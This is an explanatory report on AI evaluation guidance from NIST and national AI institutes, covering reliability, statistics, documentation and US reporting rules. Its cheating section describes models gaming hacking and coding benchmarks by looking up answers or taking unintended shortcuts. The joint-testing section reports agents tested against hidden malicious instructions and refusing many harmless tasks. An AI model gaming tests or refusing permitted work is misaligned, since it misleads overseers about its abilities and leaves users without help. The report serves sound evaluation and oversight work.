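NAAIMES (2026), the international network of national AI institutes, refers evaluators to the draft for questions specific to agents. CAISI said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. In November 2026, under its new name, it published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. NIST is taking comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

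### The case for measuring reliability

The Princeton researchers support the draft's structure but object that it concentrates on capability, usually measured as accuracy. They want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. The AI Risk Management Framework already treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other qualities of trustworthy AI.

They divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means it copes with changed conditions, such as a reworded request or a software fault. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety concerns how much harm the agent's failures cause.

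Accuracy can hide a lack of consistency. For example, two customer-service agents might each succeed in 70 per cent of test runs on ten kinds of request. The first always handles the same seven kinds correctly and always fails on the other three, so the company can send those three to its staff. The second has a 70 per cent chance of success on every kind, so the company cannot tell in advance which customers need a person. Its chance of handling a given request correctly five times in a row is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent.

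The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using 12 measures of reliability. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often handled real technical faults well but failed when an instruction was phrased differently. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. The results do not cover models released in 2026.

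They also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some agents were rightly confident that they had solved a task, but the faulty key made them look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores improved for almost all agents.

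Their main practical recommendation is to run each task several times under the same conditions and again under varied ones. They used five runs per task. NIST's draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. For 200 hacking tasks with a four-hour limit on each, for example, one run of every task takes up to 800 hours and five runs take up to 4,000. A developer might reasonably reserve repeated runs for agents that will act without supervision. The researchers similarly argue that 90 per cent accuracy may be enough for an agent whose work a person checks, but too little for one that works alone.

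When Schlenoff set out NIST's priorities in *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit*, there were no consensus standards for agents yet. NIST's treatment of reliability could therefore influence later standards, especially since the agency sends some of its drafts to standards bodies.

### Transcripts and cheating

A score can also be wrong because the model cheated. CAISI found cases of this in its own evaluations and published advice in November 2025. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives examples from hacking and coding tests.

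In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models have to find hidden codes. CAISI had not forbidden them to look up the codes or published solutions online. In CVE-Bench, models have to exploit a specified vulnerability, but they could cause the required outcome in another way, such as by overloading the server. Scores from either test could therefore include successes that did not require the skill being tested.

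NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI used language models to review transcripts because there were too many for people to read. Each reviewer receives the transcript, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples. It reports any cheating it finds, with its reasons, the relevant message numbers, and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Several reviewers score each transcript, and CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

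People still had to check the output and refine the instructions. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too many cases, because false alarms are easier to remove than missed cases are to find. Reviewers became more reliable once they were given the intended solution, because they could then recognise a shortcut.

CAISI advises evaluators to share transcripts so that others can look for cheating and check that the test conditions were the same. Those who want to keep some tasks secret can share transcripts from a representative subset. If that is impossible, they can publish the test settings and explain how they reviewed the transcripts. CAISI recommends sharing more than the five samples per evaluation that the EU's Code normally requires, and with a wider audience than the officials who receive the Code's samples.

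The coding benchmark SWE-bench shows the value of shared transcripts. Some agents could find the solution in the version history of the software they were supposed to fix. Because the benchmark's organisers had published the logs, outsiders could determine how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run a version of the test without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow internet access.

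CAISI has since removed internet access from its coding tests, but in hacking tests it lets models install software and visit approved websites. It has also rewritten its instructions because some old rules were too strict. In CVE-Bench, for example, models may now download the target software's source code, as human researchers often do, but may not look up an existing attack.

Evaluators must also enforce such rules. If the hacking model had looked up the answer in ten of its 110 successful runs, the evaluator could count those runs as failures and report 50 per cent instead of 55. A good report would give both figures and the rule the model broke.

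### Uncertainty: 150 correct answers out of 200

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), published as AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions similar to them. If a language model correctly answers 150 of 200 questions about employment law, it scores 75 per cent, but the uncertainty depends on which of the two the developer wants to know.

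An employer probably cares about generalised accuracy, because its staff will ask other questions. If the 200 questions are a random sample of such questions, the standard error is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 69 to 81 per cent, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The error arises mostly because a different sample of 200 questions might have been easier or harder.

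If only these 200 questions matter, for instance because they are all the questions in a professional exam, that source of error disappears. The remaining uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. If it always gave the same answers, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 75 per cent.

Suppose that the model always answers 140 questions correctly, always gets 40 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. Its expected score is still 150. Each of the 20 uncertain questions adds a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the number of correct answers, so the standard error of benchmark accuracy from one run is:

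√(20 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

Repeating the test reduces this error much more than the error for generalised accuracy:

| | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for these 200 questions | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard error for similar questions | 3.1 points | 2.9 points |

Running the same questions five times adds little precision to an estimate of generalised accuracy. To improve that estimate, the developer should spend its budget on new questions. It still needs repeated runs to find out which answers vary, because a correct answer in a single run could be a lucky guess.

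NIST's summary, *New Report*, warns that evaluators often give one accuracy figure without explaining which quantity it measures. Using the simple formula for benchmark accuracy makes the result look less certain than it is. Two models can also differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of questions. A developer that announces a better score should therefore say which comparison it made.

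Keller and colleagues also tried generalised linear mixed models, or GLMMs, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple model of this type estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 2 has a 73 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 27 per cent chance on one of difficulty 3. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, so the evaluator can estimate performance on questions outside the benchmark.

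The researchers applied GLMMs to results from 22 advanced language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual). The GLMM estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but usually had narrower confidence intervals.

GLMMs can also reveal problems in a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either people and models find different things hard, or the writers misjudged the difficulty.

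A set of models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about simple tables and one about the logic of arguments. Their performance varied more from question to question on the table task, while on the logic task they were more likely to answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. A developer could look for the table questions that cause trouble, but for logic it might do better to ask the model several times and compare the answers.

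The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. The method provides some ways to check them, but neither a GLMM nor the simple formula can correct for a poor choice of questions. If lawyers wrote the 200 questions about topics they found interesting, they are not a random sample of what employers ask, and the true error could be well above 3.1 points. The evaluator should record how it chose the questions, along with the number of runs and the statistical method.

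### Templates for public documentation

AI 300-1 concerns what developers publish about their models and datasets. NIST released it in July 2026 and invited comments until 16 September. It includes templates designed for every type of model (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*).

The base template for models has eight main fields, and only the one that identifies the model is required. Governance is recommended, and the other six, including evaluation, are optional. A developer can therefore publish a document that conforms to the template but contains no test results.

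The draft also has "profiles", which adapt the templates to particular uses and can make them stricter. In the default profile for models, evaluation becomes recommended, but many of its details stay optional. For the test on employment law, the entries might be:

| Field | Status in the default profile | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method | Recommended | Five runs of 200 multiple-choice questions, with automatic scoring |
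| Evaluation dataset | Recommended | Three lawyers wrote the questions in 2026. The developer keeps them private |
| Metrics and results | Recommended | 75% correct |
| Performance limitations | Recommended if tests revealed limits that users might not expect | The model often applies outdated rules on parental leave |
| Results for separate groups or topics | Optional | 82% on dismissal, 61% on working time |
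| Robustness | Optional | 71% when the questions are reworded |
| Reliability of the results | Optional | Standard error of 2.9 points for similar questions |
| Third-party evaluation | Optional | None |

A developer that left out the last four rows would still follow every recommendation about evaluation in this example. Readers would see a score of 75 per cent without learning how precise it was or that the model did much worse on working time. A developer could also leave out the first four rows and still conform to the profile, because "recommended" fields are not required.

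The default profile for datasets is stricter than the one for models, which does not require documentation to cover evaluation results. If a dataset has at least one defined purpose, its documentation must cover how the provider assessed its quality and suitability.

Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they kept the base templates flexible to suit many organisations and types of model. Any interested party can write a profile that is stricter than the base template, but not one that weakens it. For example, an employers' association could write a profile requiring outside evaluation of hiring models, with results broken down by sex and age.

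The templates standardise where developers put the information they choose to publish. If a document contains information that matches a field, it must include that field and use it to give the information or refer to it. A document that reports a favourable score only in an introductory paragraph would not conform. This would make models easier to compare. NIST also recommends a machine-readable version, which would help people search many documents at once.

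The draft covers models but not the complete systems built from them, because NIST considers documentation of whole systems less mature. Filters that check a model's output are therefore outside the draft's scope. In the hacking example, trained refusals are part of the model, but the effect of separate filters would need documentation beyond the templates. Completed templates might not show how safe the finished product is.

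NIST expects internal records to be more thorough than public ones. It advises organisations to document their work throughout development and to consider saving partial records at milestones. It recommends leaving private and proprietary information out of published records, and notes that evaluation results can help attackers as well as customers.

### From NIST drafts to international standards

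AI 300-1 belongs to NIST's Zero Drafts project, which began in March 2025. To speed up standards work and involve more people in it, NIST collects public comments and writes a fairly complete draft before a committee starts work.

After revising AI 300-1, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposed it as a new project and SC 42 accepted the proposal, the draft would go through the usual ISO and IEC procedure, with NIST as one participant among many. Fields that are optional now could become required or be dropped.

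The project's other topic is TEVV, or testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes definitions to distinguish these terms. Evaluation is the general term for finding out how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is evaluation by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. If the CV firm shows that its tool reaches the 85 per cent accuracy set in its specification, it has verified the tool's accuracy. An employer validates the tool by finding out whether it helps them hire suitable nurses.

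In the outline, NIST says evaluators should explain what they could and could not measure, how accurate and generalisable the results are, and how the setting affected them. They should also justify their choices, such as prioritising one objective over another, and say how their results may become outdated as the system or its environment changes. NIST argues that reports on AI need longer methodology sections than reports in other fields because the systems are complex and many findings are only probabilities.

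NIST does not plan to prescribe particular tests in this standard because methods are changing too quickly. The standard would help an organisation plan and explain an evaluation, but it would not determine whether a given number of questions, such as 200, is enough. At the end of July 2026, the project was still at the outline stage.

A separate draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes how to build an assessment from several parts. An organisation starts with its objectives and follows four stages to design a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of events and tools that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. For the CV tool, one event might be an automated test on past applications, and another might have recruiters use the tool for a week. Unlike the automated test, logs and interviews from that week could show whether recruiters check the tool's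 recommendations or simply accept them, which affects how many suitable applicants an employer loses.

The comment period on the TEVV-Athlon closed on 6 October 2026. NIST intends the framework to be adaptable to many kinds of AI, including agents. As with the outline, that flexibility means two organisations could use it and produce results that are not comparable.

### How voluntary guidance can become binding

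Like ISO/IEC standards, NIST's documents become binding where a contract, a purchasing rule or a law requires their use. For example, a bank's contract to buy a language model could require the developer to complete every evaluation field in AI 300-1, even though NIST calls the fields optional. A government agency could put the same requirement in a tender.

Certification could have a similar effect. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that a certification scheme can require fields that the underlying document only recommends. A developer that wanted the certificate would have to report its evaluation method and results.

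A company is free to ignore the AI 300-1 template. But if it tells customers that its documentation conforms when the required fields are empty, it could face a claim for breach of contract or deceptive advertising, depending on the circumstances.

State law can also refer to NIST's work. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a possible defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review process while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework explaining how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer could depart from NIST's advice and still comply, but it would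 have to describe its approach publicly.

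## Guidance from national AI institutes and their international network

Most national AI institutes outside the United States cannot make a developer record anything, but they still influence what evaluators write down.

National AI institutes test models themselves as part of their work. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the institute's evaluation team, built up since November 2023, as one of the largest in the world. UK AISI tests models before and after release, and its staff decide what to log.

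Institutes also supply evaluation tools. In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, free software that runs evaluations and logs them automatically. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (2026), METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, has replaced its own software with it. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires anyone adding a test to the institute's collection on autonomous systems to build it in Inspect.

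The network's advice can also influence binding rules through people who work on both. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, is a member of the network. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the office ran some of the network's tests of hacking agents. Singapore proposed the ISO/IEC project on testing text-generating systems. The AI Office does not have to accept a test record that follows the network's advice, but its officials will know the terms and methods.

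### The International Network's best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced the new name and the UK's role as coordinator in December 2025. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

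The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, outsiders who test models for businesses and governments. *Best Practice* builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2, and NIST (2026) says the preliminary consensus behind the Network's work reflects many of the efforts of NIST's own center.

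The document covers existing tests that a program or another model scores automatically. It does not cover:

- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards
- agents, which raise extra questions about tools and test environments
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies
- tests in which experts judge professional-level work
- open-world evaluations, a new type of test
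- building new tests
- interpreting results.

This list includes many of the tests that matter most for the EU's Model Report, such as the hacking test in the earlier examples. Much of the advice on settings and logs would still be useful for these tests. The AI Security Institute expects the Network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

**Objectives.** Suppose a company hires an evaluator to test whether a language model can answer questions about employment law, and the evaluator uses the 200 questions from the earlier example. The evaluator should first write down why it is running the test and exactly what ability it wants to measure. It should also note what the test leaves out, such as drafting contracts, and measure distinct skills separately, for example by reporting one result for dismissal and another for working time.

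**Choice of benchmark.** For each benchmark it considers, the evaluator documents what the benchmark is said to measure and how well the available information supports that claim. It also documents whether the benchmark measures the ability directly, measures something related, or predicts a real outcome. For example, multiple-choice questions on employment law are related to giving good legal advice but do not measure it directly. The Network also tells evaluators to read some of the questions and check whether the best models already score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

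The protocol is the full test procedure. Evaluators should score every model's answers in the same way. They keep the prompt fixed if they want to know how well that prompt works, and may adapt it to each model if they want to know the best the model can do.

**Elicitation.** Evaluators must not try out prompts and settings on the questions they will use for the final reported result. The Network calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test.

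For the 200 questions, the evaluator might use four for experiments, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test. This prevents an inflated score but makes the result less precise. If the model gets 75 per cent of the final questions right, the standard error is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 50) = 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points

With all 200 questions, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 69–81 per cent. With fewer questions, the interval widens to about 63–87 per cent. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that an evaluator with a very large question set can use a smaller share for tuning.

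The evaluator records each change to the prompt or settings, why it made the change, and how the change affected the results. It also records the settings it tried and rejected. If the model scored 61 per cent with one prompt and 75 per cent with another, a reader could see both figures and judge whether the final test was fair.

The settings to document include the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the amount of reasoning the model may do. Evaluators should also name the company that hosts the model, because the same model can have different abilities on different hosts. For example, one host might store the model's parameters with less precision to save money. Evaluators should also state whether the model's safeguards were on or off and describe any attempts to bypass them.

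Evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, not just a summary score. If a second model scored the answers, they should keep its logs too. With the logs, they should record the model version, the host, the settings and the exact version of the test code. They should also label each log as debugging, tuning or final test, so that an outsider can tell which one produced the published score.

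To debug a test, evaluators read transcripts, especially of failed runs, and look for software faults, misunderstood instructions, refusals and cheating. They document each problem and its fix, and decide whether to repeat the affected part of the test. If a model writes that it may be in a test, evaluators should report this alongside the score and discuss how it affects the result.

These steps take time, and the Network does not say which ones an evaluator with little money should take first. France's institute, INESIA, addresses the question in a separate post, which the AI Security Institute summarises. INESIA advises evaluators to start from the decision the test will inform and to run light tests first, moving to deeper ones only if the results give a reason to.

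### Canada's advice on what to share

The Network's document is mostly about the records evaluators keep. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on a government website, covers all types of evaluation and recommends sharing as much as possible.

At a minimum, evaluators should explain the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits of the result. They should also disclose conflicts of interest, such as a payment from the developer. If a second model scored the answers, they should give its version and prompt and explain how far people checked its scores.

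ISED wants confidence intervals in almost every report. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that answers 87 correctly may not be better. If both models answered the same questions, the McNemar test in TS 4213 can detect smaller differences than a comparison of intervals.

Canada's institute makes exceptions for three kinds of material. Evaluators should not publish dangerous content, such as questions and answers about building weapons, or methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. They should also hold back a large share of their test questions, because developers might otherwise train later models on them. If a dataset is secret, the evaluator can describe how it created and checked the questions, and provide made-up, harmless examples.

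The amount of detail depends on the reader. A developer may need a full account of a weakness to fix it, a government body may receive sensitive results under controls, and the public gets a general description. The EU similarly separates disclosure from publication, but here the evaluator decides who belongs in which group.

### The UK on elicitation, safeguards and logs

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) describes a checklist that the institute's own researchers use. They set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They report which techniques worked and which failed, in a consistent format, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures.

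The institute cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. If that is right, two evaluators using different elicitation methods could test the same model and get results that seem to come from different generations of technology.

Tests of safeguards, which the Network's document leaves out, are the subject of UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The institute proposes five steps and offers developers a template with questions to answer. For the developer whose safeguards cut its model's success on hacking tasks from 55 to 6 per cent, the record might look like this:

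| Step | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| State the requirement | Safeguards must prevent criminals with moderate skills from using the model to break into company networks |
| List the safeguards | Trained refusals, a filter on outputs, identity checks for customers, and a team that responds to reports of new bypasses |
| Document the evidence | Success falls from 55% to 6%. An outside red team found two bypasses in three weeks, and the developer fixed both |
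| Plan regular reassessment | A new test every three months and after any published bypass |
| Justify the conclusion | Why the evidence and the plan are enough, with comments from an outside reviewer |

Stating the requirement is the most useful addition to a test result, because whether 6 per cent is acceptable depends on the attacker. UK AISI also sees value in publishing the justification, with redactions if necessary.

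Inspect automatically puts some of the advice on record-keeping into practice. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the software writes a log for every test, including one that crashes or that the evaluator interrupts. The log records the model, the settings, and the input, output, correct answer and score for each item. If the evaluator retries a failed test, Inspect creates a new log and keeps the old one.

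When an evaluator corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original score, and the evaluator can enter a name and a reason. This would help an authority find out why a result had changed. But the log is an ordinary file on the evaluator's computer, and the evaluator can alter other parts of it or delete it. To save space, Inspect by default records the raw exchanges with the model's host only for the first few calls and for errors. An evaluator who wants all of them must switch on full recording before the test.

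### Japan and Singapore

Japan AISI concentrates on what to evaluate. It published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* in September 2024, revised it in March 2025, and released version 1.20, with new material on agents, on 7 July 2026.

The guide is for companies that develop or provide AI systems. According to Japan AISI's summary, it lists the qualities to evaluate, with examples of risks and items to check, and discusses who should carry out an evaluation and when. The guide draws on Japan's guidelines for business, the US agency NIST's risk framework and Generative AI Profile, and a Singaporean catalogue of language-model tests. Japan AISI (2026) also lists a *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology* among its publications.

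Singapore focuses on finished applications. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) comes from the government agency IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation. The Network cites the Kit on matching metrics to business aims (such as choosing between recall and precision in hiring), running a small trial before the full test, and choosing between fixed rules and a language model for scoring.

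Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that evaluators have concentrated on models, although people encounter AI through applications. In the case of the CV-screening firm, a good score for the underlying language model is weak evidence of how well the screening tool works, because the tool adds its own instructions, filters and database.

### What the joint tests revealed about missing details

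The Network's members have tested models together to find out why their results differ. The first exercise, described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), involved the American, British and Singaporean institutes. All three tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

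| Institute | Maths: correct answers | Reading: F1 score | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, without examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On the maths test, all three institutes used step-by-step reasoning and eight worked examples, and Singapore and the US used the same examples. Their first results still differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their programs extracted the final number. After the correction, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, so about six in ten of the errors it first counted came from the test setup.

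The institutes deliberately used different prompts on the reading test to see how much the prompt mattered. The American team spent more time on its instructions and scored more than nine points higher than the British team. None of the three scores is wrong, but a reader who saw only "F1 on SQuAD2.0" could think they came from different models.

A second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test models' safeguards in ten languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, which tested agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

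In the part on fraud and leaks, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but either contained a hidden malicious instruction or were easy to carry out unsafely. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and then people judged it too.

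The larger agent passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the smaller one 23 per cent, according to the human judgements. Agents failed tasks by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing harmless tasks and, on some tasks, by being unable to operate their tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A report that gave the pass rate without defining a pass would make these other failures look like dangerous behaviour.

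The two model judges were unreliable. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one disagreed with people about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent. Their errors were usually too lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. If a judge disagreed with people on 23 per cent of tasks and always erred on the lenient side, an agent with a true pass rate of 46 per cent would appear to pass 69 per cent.

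For the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two openly available models on two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They ran each task ten times with each model, then varied one setting at a time. Most changes, such as using new prompts or removing a tool, did not significantly affect the success rate, but raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest setting reduced one model's average Intercode score by about 39 per cent.

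Seah and colleagues suggest that the other model was less affected because two further settings limited its choice of words. Recording the temperature alone would therefore not have explained the results. The institutes' full report attributes the sensitivity to "Model E", but UK AISI's summary attributes it to "Model F".

Repeated attempts were also important. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, so its score from a single attempt at each task would have depended heavily on luck. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

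The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. One Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts shown to fail. In another task, a fault in the test environment prevented the agent from downloading a file it needed. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Anyone who read only the scores would have attributed these failures to the models, though stronger agents might have found a way round the faults.

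The institutes did not name the models in this exercise because they wanted to study methods, not rank products. Outsiders can learn from the findings but cannot repeat the tests on the same models. Canada's institute wants evaluators to report the model version partly so that others can repeat their tests.

### What the texts ask evaluators to record

The Network's document, Canada's post and Inspect's automatic logs overlap a good deal:

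| Item | Network's document | Canada's post | Inspect's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes, with the host | Yes | Model name and settings |
| Prompts | Yes, with every change and its effect | Yes | The input for every item |
| Tools | Interactions with the test environment, in the logs | Not listed separately | In the messages and events for each item |
| Number of runs | Yes, with reasons | Not listed separately | A record of every run |
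| Grader checks | Comparison with human judgements, and the grader's logs | The grader's version and prompt, and the extent of human checks | Scores and later corrections |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes, in almost every report | Depends on the metrics the evaluator chose |
| Transcripts | Keep all of them | Not mentioned | Saved automatically |
| Conflicts of interest | Not mentioned | Yes | No |

Under both texts, a score is incomplete without the model version, the prompts, the uncertainty and a human check on any automatic grader. Annex XI of the AI Act lists none of these four for evaluations of general-purpose models, so a provider could use the Network's list to add detail to the Act's general requirements.

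Neither text sets a minimum number of runs or a period for keeping the logs. By contrast, signatories of the EU's Code must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for ten years. Neither text requires evaluators to give their logs to an authority or to let an outsider confirm that the logs are complete.

The Network also does not require evaluators to register their plans before they start. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes how to do it, including approval of the planned experiments before the evaluator gets access to the model. But none of the document's steps includes preregistration, so an evaluator could follow them all and still choose its main metric after seeing the results.

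## Reporting test results to the US federal government

NIST's guidance does not require developers to disclose their test results. From October 2023 to January 2025, a presidential order provided for mandatory reports to the US government on tests of the largest models. President Trump revoked it on the day he took office. Federal agencies now test new models themselves, relying mostly on developers to give them access voluntarily.

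### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

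The companies had to provide information on:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and the measures the company had taken to meet safety objectives.

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies would then report the results of tests done under it. Until the guidance existed, they had to report any red-team tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim duty covered only tests a company had run, so a developer that had never tested its model for self-replication had nothing to report on it. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires signatories to test for the risks it lists.

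The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. The general threshold is ten times the EU's. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, at about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, falls between the EU and US thresholds. Its developer would have to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report if it had signed the Code's safety chapter, but would not have to report to the Commerce Department. A model of that size would cross the US threshold if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens of text instead of 15 trillion.

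The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second to report each cluster's location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26-operation threshold for models in about 12 days, so officials could have used the reports to identify who was able to train a model above that threshold.

The legal basis for this reporting was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president prepare American industry for national defence. It lets the president demand information, reports and records from companies, including for studies of what US industry can supply.

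### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). It would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and individuals located in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time.

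A company would have had to notify BIS each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had started or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent it detailed questions. If the rule had been in force in 2025, a developer planning a training run for that June might have had this calendar:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The developer emails BIS a notification of its plans up to 15 October |
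| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | Answers due, 30 days later |
| 10 June | BIS tells the developer that its answers are incomplete |
| 24 June | Revised answers due, 14 days later |
| 1 July | BIS asks the developer to clarify a point |
| 8 July | Clarification due, seven days later, unless BIS grants an extension |
| 15 July | Next quarterly notification due |

The developer would have given most of these answers before it had a finished model to test, so the test results would have come in later quarters. But BIS would have known about a model long before its release, and would also have known about models used only internally. A company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this in each of the seven quarters after its last notification.

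The proposal required BIS's questions to cover the three subjects in the order, along with other information on safety, reliability and national security risks, but it did not specify what a test report had to contain. If a developer had reported that its model completed 55 per cent of 200 hacking tasks, whether it also had to provide the prompts, the number of attempts or the transcripts would have depended only on how BIS worded its questions.

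BIS would have treated the answers as confidential. The Defense Production Act prohibits publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The public would therefore have seen the test results only if the companies published them.

### Legal authority, burden and security

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that the order stretched the Defense Production Act too far. It said that the Act defines national defence narrowly, and that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible problems of supply and production, whereas Biden was using it to regulate AI.

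BIS anticipated this kind of objection. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software already use AI, so the government needs to know which models are available and whether they work reliably. It said the government needs the results of tests for dangerous abilities because adversaries may use the same models against the United States. BIS also relied on the Act's express permission to collect information for industry studies.

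That permission gives BIS a fairly strong case for a survey, and the proposed rule would not have stopped anyone from training or releasing a model. The case is weaker for open-ended quarterly reporting on safety, which looks more like supervising an industry than studying it. The order was revoked before the question was resolved.

BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. That looks modest for a company able to pay for a training run of this size, though BIS did invite suggestions for a less frequent schedule. The estimate assumed that the companies already had the information, so a developer with poor test records would have needed longer to answer the questions.

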